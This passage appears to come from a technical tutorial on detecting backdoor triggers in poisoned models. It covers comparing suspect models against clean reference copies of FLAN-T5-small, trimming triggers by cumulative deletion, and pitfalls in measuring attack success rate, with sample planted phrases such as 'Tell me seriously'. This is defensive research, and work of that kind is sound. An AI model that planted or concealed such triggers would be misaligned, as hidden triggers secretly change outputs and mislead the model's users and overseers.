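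Clean models respond differently to the same words. Li and colleagues list the ten tokens with the best margins towards "positive" in one poisoned and one clean copy of FLAN-T5-small, and the two lists have no words in common. Some of this difference may come from the backdoor, but much probably comes from ordinary variation in training, so the searcher should average over several reference models if possible.

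The subtraction might also help find a trigger such as "fabulous magnificent". Praise affects both models, but the planted phrase should have a much stronger effect in the suspect one. The penalty in *CSO-LLM* depends only on the direction of the change, so it doesn't reflect this difference in strength. A large λ would lose the same information, which is a reason to try several values.

Li and colleagues object to methods that assume a clean model for the task, because anyone who has one could use it instead. That is true if the clean model is good enough, but the searcher could still use a weaker or general-purpose model to learn that "blast" is a word of praise. The extra queries add little work if the searcher runs this reference model on their own computer.

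### Removing the parts that don't matter

A search that finds the true trigger may still return it with extra pixels or words. Guo and colleagues found a pattern in a traffic-sign model that covered the planted trigger but was larger. They describe a way to trim it after the search, in which the tester adds the pattern to a set of images, uses an explanation technique to find which pixels matter most in each one, and keeps those that matter in most of the images. TABOR instead uses the term that tests the trigger on a black background, which is easier to compute.

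A black-box searcher can trim the pattern by cumulative deletion, as described earlier. For a 100-pixel patch and 50 inputs, one pass takes 5,000 queries. A more careful version tests every remaining pixel before each deletion and removes the one that matters least. This takes up to 252,500 queries, which is still fewer than one sweep of the original search.

After each deletion, the tester should compare the ASR with the original pattern's, not the previous step's. With 50 inputs, a tester who accepts one changed label at every step could lower the ASR by 20 percentage points over ten deletions without noticing.

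The order of the deletions can decide what remains. Suppose a search returns "blast Tell me seriously", and both "blast" and the planted phrase "Tell me seriously" work without the other. If the tester removes "blast" first, the ASR stays high, and the planted phrase remains because deleting any of its words lowers the ASR. If the tester removes "Tell" first, "blast" keeps the ASR high, so the rest of the planted phrase gets deleted too. The tester should repeat the trimming in several orders and keep every short pattern. Testing each pattern on a reference model can help separate the planted phrase from "blast", which is a word of praise.

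Trimming also can't restore parts that the search missed, so it wouldn't raise TABOR's low recall.
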